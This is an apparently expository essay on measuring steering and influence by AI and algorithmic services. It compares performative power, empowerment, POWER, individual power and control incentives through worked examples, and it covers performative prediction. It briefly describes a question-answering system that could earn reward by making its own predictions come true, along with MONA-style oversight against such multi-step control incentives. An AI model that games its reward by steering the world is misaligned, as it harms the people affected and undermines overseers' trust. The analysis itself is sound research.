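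Designers can sometimes cut the first arrow of the same path, which runs from the decision to the thing it influences. Everitt and colleagues discuss a question-answering system that earns a reward for correct answers. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt and investors believe it, the company may fail for that reason, and the system earns its reward. As a remedy, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed tossing a coin after each question. If the coin lands heads, people read the answer, but the system gets no reward even if the answer is right. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system gets a reward if the answer turns out to be right. The system can then never earn a reward by changing the world, although the answers that people read can still bankrupt a company.

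### One decision, an optimal policy and a correct diagram

The criterion depends only on the arrows, so it can't show how strong an incentive is. If angry posts earned 5.01 clicks instead of 8, the diagram would be the same. Everitt and colleagues accept this limitation but point out that analysts can use the diagram before anyone has measured how strongly the variables affect each other.

The theorems cover an agent that decides once. That decision can be the choice of a whole policy for many later actions, but the theorems don't analyze each action separately. Such an analysis is difficult because the best choice now may depend on later choices. For example, making a user angry on Monday may be useful only if the system shows her angry posts on Tuesday. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) calls this kind of dependence "strategic reliance", a term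 from Koller and Milch. One decision relies on another if changing only the second decision's rule can change which rules are best for the first.

*MONA* (2025) applies the 2021 criterion to each action of a system that acts over many steps. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action has a control incentive on every state and reward from that step onwards. Friday's clicks can count towards the reward for Monday's posts, so the system has a control incentive on Friday's opinions. MONA instead rewards each action only with that step's own reward and an overseer's approval, so the control incentive covers only the current state, reward and approval. Monday's posts may still affect what users think on Friday, but the system isn't rewarded for this effect unless the overseer approved the posts because of it.

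The definition of a control incentive applies to agents that choose the best policy available. Carey and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an analyst can predict an agent's behaviour without knowing how it works inside, as long as the agent is capable enough to find what helps it. A weaker system may have the incentive and never act on it. If the recommender has never shown angry posts to a calm user, it may not discover that they lead to 8 clicks, and so it will keep showing calm ones.

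The results depend on how accurate the diagram's arrows are. Everitt and colleagues say that designers often know many of the arrows because they chose the agent's objective and inputs. This applies to the arrow from clicks to utility, but much less to the arrow from posts to opinions, which depends on how people react. Everitt and colleagues also say that diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, as a user's reactions may after a year of recommendations.

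*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm for drawing the utility part of the diagram. It splits the total value into local contributions, one for each variable in a given causal graph. Every variable with a nonzero contribution gets its own utility node, with arrows from that variable and its direct effects. Because the algorithm needs the causal graph as input, it cannot supply a missing arrow from posts to opinions.

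*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses these diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. There too, arrows into the agent's decision represent the information available to it, so an analyst who leaves out something the agent can observe will be analysing an agent with less information.

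## Whether the measures agree: one example scored by all of them

Suppose 1,000 drivers all take road B to work, and two navigation services can each influence them. Service L can stay silent or send all 1,000 drivers to road A. Service S can stay silent or redirect one driver of its choice. The drivers always obey, each service acts only once, and everyone then stays on the road they have taken. The reference action is silence.

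If a change of road counts as a distance of 1, L's performative power P is 1 because it can move every driver. S can move one driver in 1,000, so its P is 0.001.

Empowerment reverses this ranking. If each service can see which road every driver takes, L can produce two arrangements of traffic, with everyone on B or everyone on A, so its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. S can produce 1,001 arrangements, one with everyone on B and one for each driver it could redirect, so its empowerment is log₂ 1,001, or about 9.97 bits.

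POWER is also higher for S. If every arrangement has an independent reward between 0 and 1, the earlier formula for k permanent outcomes, k/(k + 1), gives 2/3 for L and 1,001/1,002 for S.

| Measure | Service L | Service S | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performative power | 1 | 0.001 | L |
| Average causal effect on the number of drivers on A | 1,000 | 1 | L |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 9.97 bits | S |
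| POWER | 0.667 | 0.999 | S |
| Individual power of the service | 1 bit | 9.97 bits | S |
| Individual power that the average driver can lose | 1 bit | 0.001 bits | L |
| Information flow, if the service always stays silent | 0 | 0 | equal |
| Control incentive on the drivers' roads, if the service earns money for each driver on A | yes | yes | equal |

The ranking by individual power depends on whose power we calculate. If we treat each service as a person and each arrangement it can produce as a goal, S has more power. If we instead calculate how much power each service can take from the drivers, L ranks higher. Here we assume that a driver who gets no instruction can take whichever road she wants, and that a driver who gets one always obeys it. An instruction then reduces a driver's attainable roads from two to one, and her individual power from 1 bit to zero. L can do this to every driver,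 but S can do it to only one.

If a service always stays silent, its information flow is zero, but the scores for what it could do stay the same. The control incentive is the only row that depends on what the service gains, and neither service would have a control incentive if they earned a fixed fee.

### When every measure has to agree

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, compares actors by the set of futures each can bring about. If one actor's set contains another's, the first actor scores at least as high on any measure that never falls when the set grows, and Oberman counts POWER and empowerment among these. These measures can rank two actors differently only when neither set contains the other, as with L and S. The only arrangement that both services can produce is the one with everyone on B.

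The options that Tarsney could not rank by power are a similar case. He represents each option by the set of lotteries over outcomes that it leaves available.

If one company bought both services and could use either, it could produce 1,002 arrangements. It would score at least as high as either L or S on performative power, empowerment and POWER. The size of the gain would still depend on the measure. For the owner of S, P would rise a thousandfold, while empowerment would rise by about 0.001 bits.

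Oberman's argument does not cover information flow, which depends on how often an actor uses each option. It does not cover individual power either, because extra options can make people choose the wrong one.

Oberman also proves a case in which an advisor's power rises as a person's power falls. In his model, a person follows an advisor's messages a certain fraction of the time and otherwise ignores them and follows her own plan. If the advisor can recommend anything the person could do herself, increasing that fraction gives the advisor at least as many possible results, so every measure in the class rises or stays the same. What the person can guarantee herself, whatever the advisor says, falls or stays the same for every possible goal.

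The condition on the advisor's messages is necessary. Suppose an advisor wants a driver to take road A, which she would take without any advice, but the advisor can only say "take road B". The advisor then does worse as the driver becomes more obedient.

His measure of the advisor's power is similar to performative power. It is the largest total variation distance between the distributions of outcomes with and without the advice. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event, so it doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If we apply the measure to the whole city's traffic, L and S both score 1, because each can bring about an arrangement that would otherwise never occur. If we apply it to each driver separately and take the average, L scores 1 and S scores 0.001, the same as with P.

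### What the service can see

Empowerment ranks S above L only if the services can tell individual drivers apart. The table shows the effect of changing the sensor.

| What the service sees afterwards | Empowerment of L | Empowerment of S |
|---|---|---|
| Every driver's road | 1 bit | 9.97 bits |
| The number of drivers on A | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The road of one named driver, picked at random | 1 bit | 0.011 bits |

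If S sees only the total, all of its redirections look the same, so it can distinguish only two results. In the last row, S does not know in advance which driver it will see. The best it can do is redirect each driver equally often, which gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has moved the driver it sees. The uncertainty in such a rare event is only 0.011 bits.

The sensor also determines whether empowerment includes what happens along the way. Turner and colleagues give an example where two states have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one offers more control. Suppose Ana first chooses between two cafés and then leaves her car for good in one of two car parks. In one town, each café leads to a different car park. In another, she can reach both car parks from either café. In both towns, she can be in two places after one step and two places after two steps, so her empowerment is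 one bit at every horizon.

POWER does differ between the towns. With a discount rate of 0.5 and independent rewards between 0 and 1, it is 0.62 in the first town and 0.67 in the second, where Ana can pick the best café and the best car park separately. Turner and colleagues point out that empowerment could also differ if it counted whole paths. Ana has two possible paths in the first town and four in the second, so her empowerment would be one bit in the first and two bits in the second.

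They also give an example where empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles on a long-run value. POWER does settle as the discount rate approaches 1.

### How similar outcomes affect POWER

S has high POWER because the rewards for different arrangements are independent. Moving Ana to road A might be worth 0.9 while moving Ben is worth 0.1, even though 999 of the 1,000 drivers stay on B in both cases. The next table compares this set of goals with two others.

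| Goals in the average | POWER of L | POWER of S |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reward for every arrangement | 0.667 | 0.999 |
| Independent value for each driver on A | 0.0073 | 0.0010 |
| The same value for every driver on A | 0.25 | 0.00025 |

In the middle row, each driver on A adds a random value between −1 and 1, and the reward is the total divided by the number of drivers, 1,000. L has to take all the drivers or none, so most of the positive and negative values cancel out. S can pick the most valuable driver, but only one. L scores about seven times higher than S. With ten drivers instead of 1,000, S would be slightly ahead, at 0.082 against 0.073.

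The bottom row gives an exact relation between POWER and performative power. This result and the limit on capacity below are calculations made here, and no published paper has checked them. Suppose the reward is *a* times the share of drivers on A, where *a* is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Everyone starts on B, so silence earns nothing. When *a* is positive, the best choice is to move as many drivers as possible, which earns *a* × P. When *a* is negative, the best choice is silence. Since *a* is positive half the time and then averages one half,

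average option value = ½ × ½ × P = P/4

The option value is how much more the service earns, on average, than it would by staying silent. It equals POWER here because the outcomes are permanent and silence earns zero.

The result is different if drivers start on both roads. Suppose a service can raise the share on A by *u* or lower it by *d*. The same reasoning gives an average option value of (*u* + *d*)/4. Neither *u* nor *d* can exceed P, so the option value is at most P/2. It can be zero even when P is 1, as in the earlier example where the two halves of a city's drivers swap roads.

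A similar limit holds for many other goals. If the reward can change by at most K for each unit of average distance between the drivers' old and new data, no action's reward can exceed the reference action's by more than K × P. Hardt and colleagues use the same kind of assumption in their proof about predictive accuracy. The limit is nearly useless when rewards are independent, because moving one driver in 1,000 can then change the reward by almost 1. That makes K about 1,000, so the limit for S is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

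P is therefore a good guide to option value when small changes in behaviour have small consequences, but a poor one when one person's behaviour matters far more than everyone else's. For example, a service that could send only the mayor's driver the wrong way would have a P of 0.001, even though that might be the only change that mattered.

### A limit on capacity

Performative power also limits empowerment in one special case. Suppose the service has only the reference action and one alternative, and that the distance is 1 if a driver's choice changes and 0 otherwise. The capacity from the service's action to the choice of one randomly picked driver is then at most P bits. The proof has four steps:

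1. Pick a driver at random and consider what she would do under each action. By the definition of P, her two choices differ with probability P.
2. Imagine a signal that reveals the service's action whenever her two choices differ, and is blank otherwise. Engineers call this an erasure channel. The action gets through with probability P, so the capacity is P bits.
3. Someone who received only this signal could imitate the driver's choice with the right probabilities. If the signal is blank, they draw a case at random in which the two choices are the same, and report that choice. If it shows the action, they draw a case in which the choices differ, and report the one made under that action.
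4. Processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so the driver's real choice carries at most P bits about the action. In technical terms, it is a degraded version of the erasure channel.

The proof requires someone to set the action independently of which driver is picked. It holds whether or not the observer knows who the driver is.

L reaches the limit, with P = 1 and a capacity of 1 bit. If S could redirect only one particular driver, its capacity would be 0.001 bits when the observer knows who the driver is and about 0.0005 bits otherwise.

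Capacity can also be well below P. In the earlier example, Ana follows a recommendation three times in four and otherwise takes the other road. Changing the recommendation from the bridge to the tunnel changes her road at least half the time, so P is at least 0.5, but the capacity is only 0.19 bits.

The limit no longer holds when the service has more alternatives. With all 1,000 possible redirections available, S has a capacity of 0.011 bits over a random named driver, eleven times its P. A regulator could use the limit for a single yes-or-no change, but not for everything a platform might do.

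### From individual power to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power with empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. Suppose Ana has one of N possible goals, all equally likely, and an observer watches where she goes for a fixed number of steps. Goal revelation is the mutual information between her goal and her path. It measures how much the observer learns about what she wanted, and it can be at most log₂ N bits. They prove that

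floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

All four quantities describe Ana, and the assistant or service she deals with follows a fixed policy. Empowerment is the channel capacity from her actions to her whole path, where her actions can depend on what she sees along the way.

For the floor, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that no path satisfies two goals. The observer guesses that Ana wanted whichever goal her path satisfied. This guess is right at least as often as she attains her goal on average, which is at least 2^I/N of the time, where I is her individual power. The error rate *e* is therefore at most 1 − 2^I/N. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain after a guess with a given error rate:

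remaining uncertainty ≤ h(*e*) + *e* log₂(N − 1)

In the formula, h(*e*) is the entropy of an event with probability *e*. The floor is log₂ N minus this limit, or zero if Ana's individual power is too low for the guess to beat chance. The floor rises with her individual power and reaches log₂ N when that power is at its maximum.

Suppose Ana has two possible goals and would attain each with probability 0.9. With an exponent of 1 in the formula for individual power, *e* is at most 0.1 and the floor is 0.53 bits. With the exponent of 2 that Heitzig and Potham suggest, the floor is only 0.30 bits, although Ana succeeds just as often.

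Goal revelation cannot exceed directed information, the quantity behind closed-loop empowerment, because Ana's goal can affect her path only through her actions. The usual rule that processing a signal cannot add information is not enough to prove this limit, because Ana may react to what she sees. For example, if the traffic is pure chance and her only action is to report whether it matched her goal, an observer can learn about the goal from the traffic and the report together, though not from the traffic alone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use a result that James Massey proved in 1990 for channels with feedback.

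Goal revelation and directed information are equal if Ana's actions depend only on her goal and what she has seen. If she also tries roads at random, directed information includes the effects of this randomness, which reveal nothing about her goal.

The last step follows from the definition of empowerment, which is the highest directed information over every way Ana could behave. Her actual behavior is one of those ways, so its directed information cannot exceed her empowerment.

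The chain applies to the floor, not to individual power itself. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment when a fully rational person makes a single choice, every outcome is a goal and the exponent is 1. Suppose Ana has two buttons, and each produces its intended result nine times in ten and the other result otherwise. Her individual power is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits. The floor, goal revelation, directed information and empowerment are all 0.53 bits.

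### High scores with no attainable goals

The inequalities do not hold in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that a person can have high empowerment without being able to attain any of her goals. In their example, a person has four goals, each to enter a particular room, and three steps in which to act. An assistant can either unlock the rooms or connect a board of seven switches unrelated to her goals.

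| Assistant's choice | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Attainable goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the switches | 9 bits | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Unlock the rooms | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 4 of 4 |

With the switches connected, she can flip any of the seven or do nothing at each step. This gives 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits. With the rooms unlocked, she can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one, which gives 13 paths. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would leave her locked out of the rooms. Adding switches or steps can make the difference as large as we like.

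She could use the switches to signal which room she wanted, and goal revelation could then rise to 2 bits even though she still couldn't enter the room.

Service S has a similar problem if the only goals that matter are having everyone on A and having everyone on B. It has 9.97 bits of empowerment but can attain only one of these goals, while L has 1 bit and can attain both.

High goal revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. Suppose Ana has two possible goals, and a car's controls take her where she wants to go with probability 0.9. Otherwise the car breaks down in the same way whichever goal she has. The observer learns her goal unless the car breaks down, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the controls without telling her, her destination still reveals her goal to anyone who knows about the swap, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But she never attains either goal,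 because she always ends up in the wrong place or breaks down, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

The example assumes that Ana keeps using the controls as before. If she noticed the swap, she could reverse her choices and succeed 90% of the time again. Empowerment and goal revelation may therefore better indicate what she could learn to do than what she can do now. Individual power depends on the model of her behaviour, so it would also be wrong if an analyst mistakenly assumed that she would adapt.

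Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give a floor on goal revelation that a company could calculate from its records, even if some paths satisfy several goals. It uses the share of people who attain their goal, *p*, and the share who would do so if goals and paths were matched at random, *q*:

floor = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

With four goals and one satisfied on every trip, *q* is 0.25. The floor is 0.96 bits if 80% of users get what they want, but it is still 0.42 bits if nobody does, because each trip then rules out one possible goal. Anyone using this figure to monitor users' power therefore needs to check that *p* is larger than *q*, and to know what each user was trying to do, which ordinary trip records may not show.

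### How often the measures differ in random environments

The switches and swapped controls are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person chooses among eight actions that lead to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Any of the outcomes can be her goal, and she takes the action most likely to produce it.

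The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. The theorem requires this, so the result is mainly a check on the proof and the code. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits. Average individual power was 1.228 bits, which again shows that individual power can be larger than empowerment.

An observer started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the person's goal. Seeing the outcome removed about 0.50 bits. Of the rest, 1.69 bits remained because the actions had unreliable results, and 0.14 bits because different goals sometimes led her to take the same action.

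The table shows how similarly the measures ranked the 50 states in each environment. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Measures compared | Average Kendall's τ | Environments with the same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.58 | not reported |

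A τ of 0.58 means that two measures put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. Two measures that each picked the best of 50 states at random would agree only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement on the best state when they compare it to a coin flip. When the measures disagreed, the difference was usually small. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

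Agreement fell as the environments became larger. The τ between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, and 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Real services have far more outcomes and actions.

The simulation's design also makes the measures more likely to agree, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge. Every outcome is a possible goal, so the simulation has no equivalent of the useless switches, and nobody has swapped the controls. The figures are therefore a poor guide to real platforms, where many of the things a person can change may not matter to her.

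The preprint is dated November 2026, and its authors disclose heavy use of AI. Anthropic's Claude models drafted the text, did the mathematical derivations and wrote the code, while one author chose the questions and directed the revisions. The authors also used new instances of Claude and Google's Gemini to look for mistakes. The main proof is short and relies on well-known results, and readers can check the small examples by hand, so an error would probably be easy to find.

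Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not discuss performative power, and the example of L and S shows that it has no simple place in the chain. P is larger for L but empowerment is larger for S, so calculating either measure from the other requires more information about the actions, the sensor and how people respond.

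## How a system can steer people without aiming to

Performative power doesn't depend on the firm's objective, so it is the same for a firm that wants to change what people do and a firm that could change their behavior just as much but has never thought about doing so.

A company can also steer people in ways that hurt the company itself. In 2020, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, gave the example of a bank that estimates each loan applicant's risk of default and charges risky applicants more interest. The extra interest makes them more likely to default, so the bank's predictions increase the number of defaults even though it wants its money back. Its records then seem to confirm that the applicants were risky.

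### A forecast that feeds back

Suppose a navigation service covers many similar towns and publishes a forecast θ of the probability that a town's petrol stations will run dry that day. Drivers who see a high forecast rush to fill their tanks, which makes the actual chance of a shortage 0.2 + 0.6θ. That chance is 20% when θ is 0 and 80% when θ is 1.

The service begins with a forecast of zero. Each month it retrains and publishes the share of days with shortages in the previous month as its new forecast. That share is the single forecast that minimizes squared error on the data it has collected.

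| Month | Forecast | Share of days with a shortage | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.232 |
| 3 | 0.320 | 0.392 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.392 | 0.435 | 0.248 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Shortages rise from 20% of days to 50%, although no step is meant to cause them. Each update closes 40% of the remaining gap between the forecast and 50%, so after eight updates the forecast is within one percentage point of 50%. At 50%, the forecast matches the actual shortage rate, so retraining no longer changes it.

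A forecast with this property is performatively stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there give no reason to doubt the forecast.

The last column of the table shows that retraining also made the forecasts worse. The squared error is (1 − θ)² on a day with a shortage and θ² on a day without one. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

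expected squared error = 0.20 + 0.20θ − 0.20θ²

This is 0.20 at both ends of the range and 0.25 in the middle. Each update used the forecast that best fit the previous month's data, but together the updates led to the worst forecast available.

A learner that accounts for its own effect would publish 0 or 1. A forecast of 0 is wrong on one day in five, but it keeps shortages rare and therefore easier to predict. The expected squared error is the outcome's variance plus the square of the gap between the forecast and the true rate. A forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.25, all from variance. A forecast of 0 has a lower error of 0.20, with 0.16 from variance and 0.04 from the gap, so accepting a small systematic error reduces the total.

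This learner does just as well with shortages on 80% of days as on 20%. If it searches by small adjustments, it will end at 0 if it starts just below 0.5 and at 1 if it starts just above. It has a control incentive on shortages because they affect its accuracy, but its objective doesn't favor more or fewer of them.

The two learners have the same P if we compare them from the same forecast. Let the distance be 1 if a town's outcome changes and 0 otherwise. Assume also that chance events are the same under each forecast, as we did for one version of Ben's coin toss. From a reference forecast of 0.5, switching to 0 or 1 changes the outcome in 30% of towns, so P is 0.3 for both learners. From a reference forecast of 0, P is 0.6 for both.

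If a regulator instead used each learner's current forecast as the reference, the retraining service at 0.5 would score 0.3 and the learner at 0 would score 0.6. The difference would not come from their aims, since a service that had published 0 for years without checking the results would also score 0.6.

The influence a system exercises is an equally poor guide to its aims in this example. Starting from a forecast of 0, the retraining service increases shortages by 30 percentage points, while the learner that takes its own effect into account can leave the forecast at 0 and change nothing.

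### Ex-ante and ex-post optimization

Hardt and colleagues call the retraining service's method ex-ante optimization, which means fitting a predictor to data already collected. Ex-post optimization means choosing a predictor for its performance on the data it will itself bring about. They separate the two with an identity that holds for any earlier predictor φ:

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

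R(φ, θ) is the average loss of predictor θ on the data that φ produces. The performative risk, PR(θ), is the average loss of θ on the data that θ itself produces. The first term on the right measures how well θ fits the old data, and the bracket measures how much its loss rises or falls because it changes the data.

If the petrol service currently forecasts 0.5, changing the forecast to 0 gives a loss of 0.50 on the old data, because half of those days had shortages. Adding the bracket, which is −0.30, gives a performative risk of 0.20. Ex-ante optimization minimizes only the first term, so it keeps the forecast of 0.5, whose loss on the old data is 0.25.

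Old data alone usually cannot show what the bracket will be. For ex-post optimization, Hardt and colleagues list randomized experiments, A/B tests (which give different users different versions) and explicit models of how people respond. A team that tries five forecasts in live towns and keeps the most accurate is therefore doing ex-post optimization, even if nobody on the team has thought about causing shortages, and this selection can introduce an aim that nobody wrote down.

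A small trial can also mislead the team. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider a company that tests a routing model on users in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test users behave in ways that confirm the predictions and the wider population does the opposite. They prove limits on the model's error that depend on the share of test users who changed their route because of it. They also describe a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it reliably.

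Ex-ante and ex-post optimization sometimes give nearly the same answer. In their 2020 paper, Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors use the example of a coin whose bias depends on a known feature and on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by a fifth of a point. The stable forecast is 62.5%, which is exactly how often the coin then lands heads. The ex-post forecast is 66.7%, but the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. This exaggeration reduces the squared error only from 0.2344 to 0.2333.

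Much of the difference between the coin and the petrol forecast comes from how strongly people respond. In the petrol example, each extra point in the forecast adds 0.6 points to the chance of a shortage. Retraining would settle on a stable forecast for any response below 1 point. But if we keep the stable forecast at 0.5 and change only the strength of the response, that forecast is the best one only when the response is below 0.5 points. When the response is between 0.5 and 1 point, retraining reliably leads to the worst forecast.

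In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove a general version of this. For well-behaved losses, retraining converges if the response is weaker than a certain threshold, but the performative risk is guaranteed to be convex only up to half that threshold. Convexity ensures that gradual improvement cannot get stuck at a poor solution. They also construct a case in which the stable point is the worst choice and the loss from choosing it can be arbitrarily large.

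An earlier theorem showed that stable and optimal predictors must be close together when the loss satisfies certain conditions. Miller and colleagues reply that the distance it allows is often too large to be useful. For the petrol forecast, the theorem allows a distance of 0.6, which excludes nothing because every possible forecast is within 0.5 of the stable one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also concludes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

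### A ceiling on what steering can gain

Hardt and colleagues prove a limit on how much accuracy a firm loses by using ex-ante optimization:

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4L_zP

Here θ_SL is the ex-ante predictor, θ_PO is the ex-post predictor, and L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance between data points. The reasoning can be put in four steps:

1. On the old data, the ex-ante predictor does at least as well as the ex-post one, because it is the best predictor for those data.
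2. Every action leaves the population's data within an average distance P of the reference action's data. The data from any two actions are therefore within 2P of each other.
3. Replacing the data from one action with the data from another changes a predictor's loss by at most L_z × 2P.
4. Each predictor's loss can change by this much when we replace the old data with the data it produces. The ex-post predictor can therefore end up ahead by at most 4L_zP.

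In the petrol example, L_z is 1 because a change in the outcome alters the squared error by at most 1. From a reference of 0.5, the limit is 4 × 1 × 0.3 = 1.2, but the actual gain from steering is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. This limit is uninformative because a squared error between 0 and 1 cannot improve by more than 1.

If the old data come from the reference action, they are within P of the data from any other action, so the limit halves to 0.6. Retraining at 0.5 also leaves the forecast unchanged, so the ex-ante predictor's data don't change and the limit falls to 0.3, which is still six times the true gain.

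The next table keeps the stable forecast at 0.5 and varies the strength of drivers' responses.

| Added chance of a shortage per point of forecast | P | 4L_zP | Accuracy gained by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.15 |

In the first two rows the service could change the outcome in 10% or 20% of towns, but doing so would make its forecasts less accurate. So not every loss function lets a firm with positive performative power gain from changing conditions, although Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that such a firm can gain. They also warn that the bound may not be tight. It is safer to conclude only that a firm with no performative power has nothing to gain by steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm without this power to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price.

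A different objective can make steering profitable in every row. If the service also sold petrol cans and earned one unit for each town with a shortage, it would do best to publish a forecast of 1. In the third row, that forecast would raise shortages from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.3 per town. This equals P, the most the service could gain under the earlier limit on rewards. P limits the gain for both objectives, but we can't tell from P which objective the service has.

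Competition can make firms that take their own effects into account behave like firms that only retrain. Hardt and colleagues return to the economy where participants pick firms at random and give all firms the same loss function. As the number of firms grows, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a stable point of the corresponding monopoly. If the firms collude, they choose the monopoly's ex-post optimum instead.

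In the petrol example, two competing firms are enough to remove the benefit of deliberate steering. Suppose the chance of a shortage is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the average of their two forecasts. Each firm's forecast then has half the effect a single firm's forecast had, and if one firm publishes 0.5, the other's most accurate forecast is also 0.5. Both firms would steer if that made their forecasts more accurate, but it doesn't, so they publish the same forecast as an honest retrainer. If they merged, the new company would publish 0 or 1.

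### A cutoff that rises

Ex-post optimization can impose costs on people even when the firm only wants accurate decisions. Hardt and colleagues show this with their strategic classification model, using a cutoff on a single score. Raising a score costs as much as the distance, and people will again spend at most the surplus Δγ. The higher score does not change whether they deserve approval. The two cutoffs are related by

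θ_PO = θ_SL + Δγ

Suppose a lender trains a model on scores from before anyone adapted to it. It sets the cutoff at 600, where an applicant is as likely to repay as to default. If applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 40 points to get approved, everyone who starts between 560 and 600 reaches the cutoff. The lender then approves these applicants, even though they are more likely to default than to repay.

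A lender that anticipates this will set the cutoff at 640, which only people who start at 600 or above will make the effort to reach. Its decisions are then as accurate as if nobody had adapted. But applicants who start between 600 and 640 now have to work for a loan they could previously get without effort. For someone who starts at 600, that work cancels out the loan's entire advantage over the alternative.

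The lender chooses 640 because it foresees how applicants will respond. Its aim is to make accurate decisions, and nobody at the lender has to want applicants to spend this effort.

### Does power require intention?

Whether such cases count as power depends partly on an old dispute about what the word means. Bertrand Russell, in *The Forms of Power* (1938), defined power as "the production of intended effects". The sociologist Max Weber defined it as people's chance of realizing their will even when others resist (quoted in *Studying Power*, on the website Who Rules America). On Russell's definition, the petrol service that raised shortages from 20% to 50% of days did not exercise power, because nobody intended that result.

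In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl instead used a comparison: one person has power over another to the extent that he can get the other to do something the other would not otherwise do. P makes a similar comparison with the reference action. The phrase "get the other to do" may suggest a purpose, but the comparison doesn't require one.

The best argument for including intention is that power should be something its owner can use. In the earlier example, half of all drivers follow a service's recommendations and the other half defy them. If the service can't tell the two groups apart, changing its recommendation makes every driver switch roads, so P is 1. But it can't choose which road a particular driver takes or change how many drivers take each road. Its empowerment over a randomly chosen driver is zero. Russell's definition explains why it would be odd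 to call such a service powerful.

Intention also distinguishes power from accidental influence. A lorry that breaks down on a bridge may send a thousand drivers through a nearby tunnel, but few people would call its driver powerful.

Russell thought his definition made power a matter of degree, at least roughly. If two people have similar desires and one achieves everything the other does and more, that person has more power. But he saw no exact way to compare two artists who both want to paint well and get rich if one only paints well and the other only gets rich. Services L and S are hard to compare for the same reason, because each can do things the other cannot.

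One argument against requiring intention is that people in a town without petrol have the same problem whether the company planned the shortage or caused it by retraining its model. Another is that outsiders can measure how drivers respond to a forecast more easily than they can establish what the company intended, especially if its employees had different reasons for their decisions.

Requiring intention can also excuse people who benefit without having to act. Lukes and Haglund's *Power and Luck* discusses the claim that people who get what they want without trying are lucky, not powerful. Suppose an oil company owns the petrol service and makes more money during shortages. While nobody at the company knows that the forecasts cause the shortages, luck seems a fair description. Once its managers find out and decide to leave the forecasts alone, luck is a much less convincing explanation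 of its profits.

The philosopher Peter Morriss treats power as an ability, which people can have without using it. Guido Parietti's *On the Concept of Power* similarly calls power the modal concept of politics, meaning that it concerns what is possible. On this view, the lorry driver had the power to block the bridge all along, because he could have stopped there on purpose, but he did not exercise it when his lorry broke down. The oil company likewise has power over shortages if it could change the forecasts to cause more or fewer of them, even if it has never tried.

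An ability account seems to fit P best, since both concern possible actions. However, P does not require the actor to know which action would produce which result, as the example of drivers who defy recommendations shows. A high P is therefore better evidence that the actor can change behaviour than that it can produce the results it chooses. On this account, it also matters who has the ability. A program that only retrains cannot try to cause a shortage, but the company that runs it can replace the program.

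An institution can aim to influence people even when its software only predicts. Rodemann and colleagues describe public employment services that use a model to predict which job seekers are at risk of long-term unemployment, then offer those people training in the hope that the prediction will turn out wrong. Someone who examined only the model would find no intention to influence people, although that is the programme's purpose.

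The choice between these definitions doesn't change the value of P or the number of towns without petrol, but it matters when a law or an accusation depends on the word. If a rule against misusing power required intention, it would probably not cover the bank whose interest rates cause defaults. A rule that made it an offence just to have a large capacity would cover the flood warning service that can get a whole valley evacuated. A regulator could use capacity to decide which firms to examine, and consider what they knew and intended when deciding whom to blame.

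## When steering capacity gets used, and how to test for it

A service with high performative power may never use it. If it does, the cause may be the operator's choice of model, the training process or the system's own goals.

An operator can choose a model because of its effects. For example, a navigation company might pick a forecasting model because it sends drivers past certain shops. Evidence of this would be in the company's records of which models it compared.

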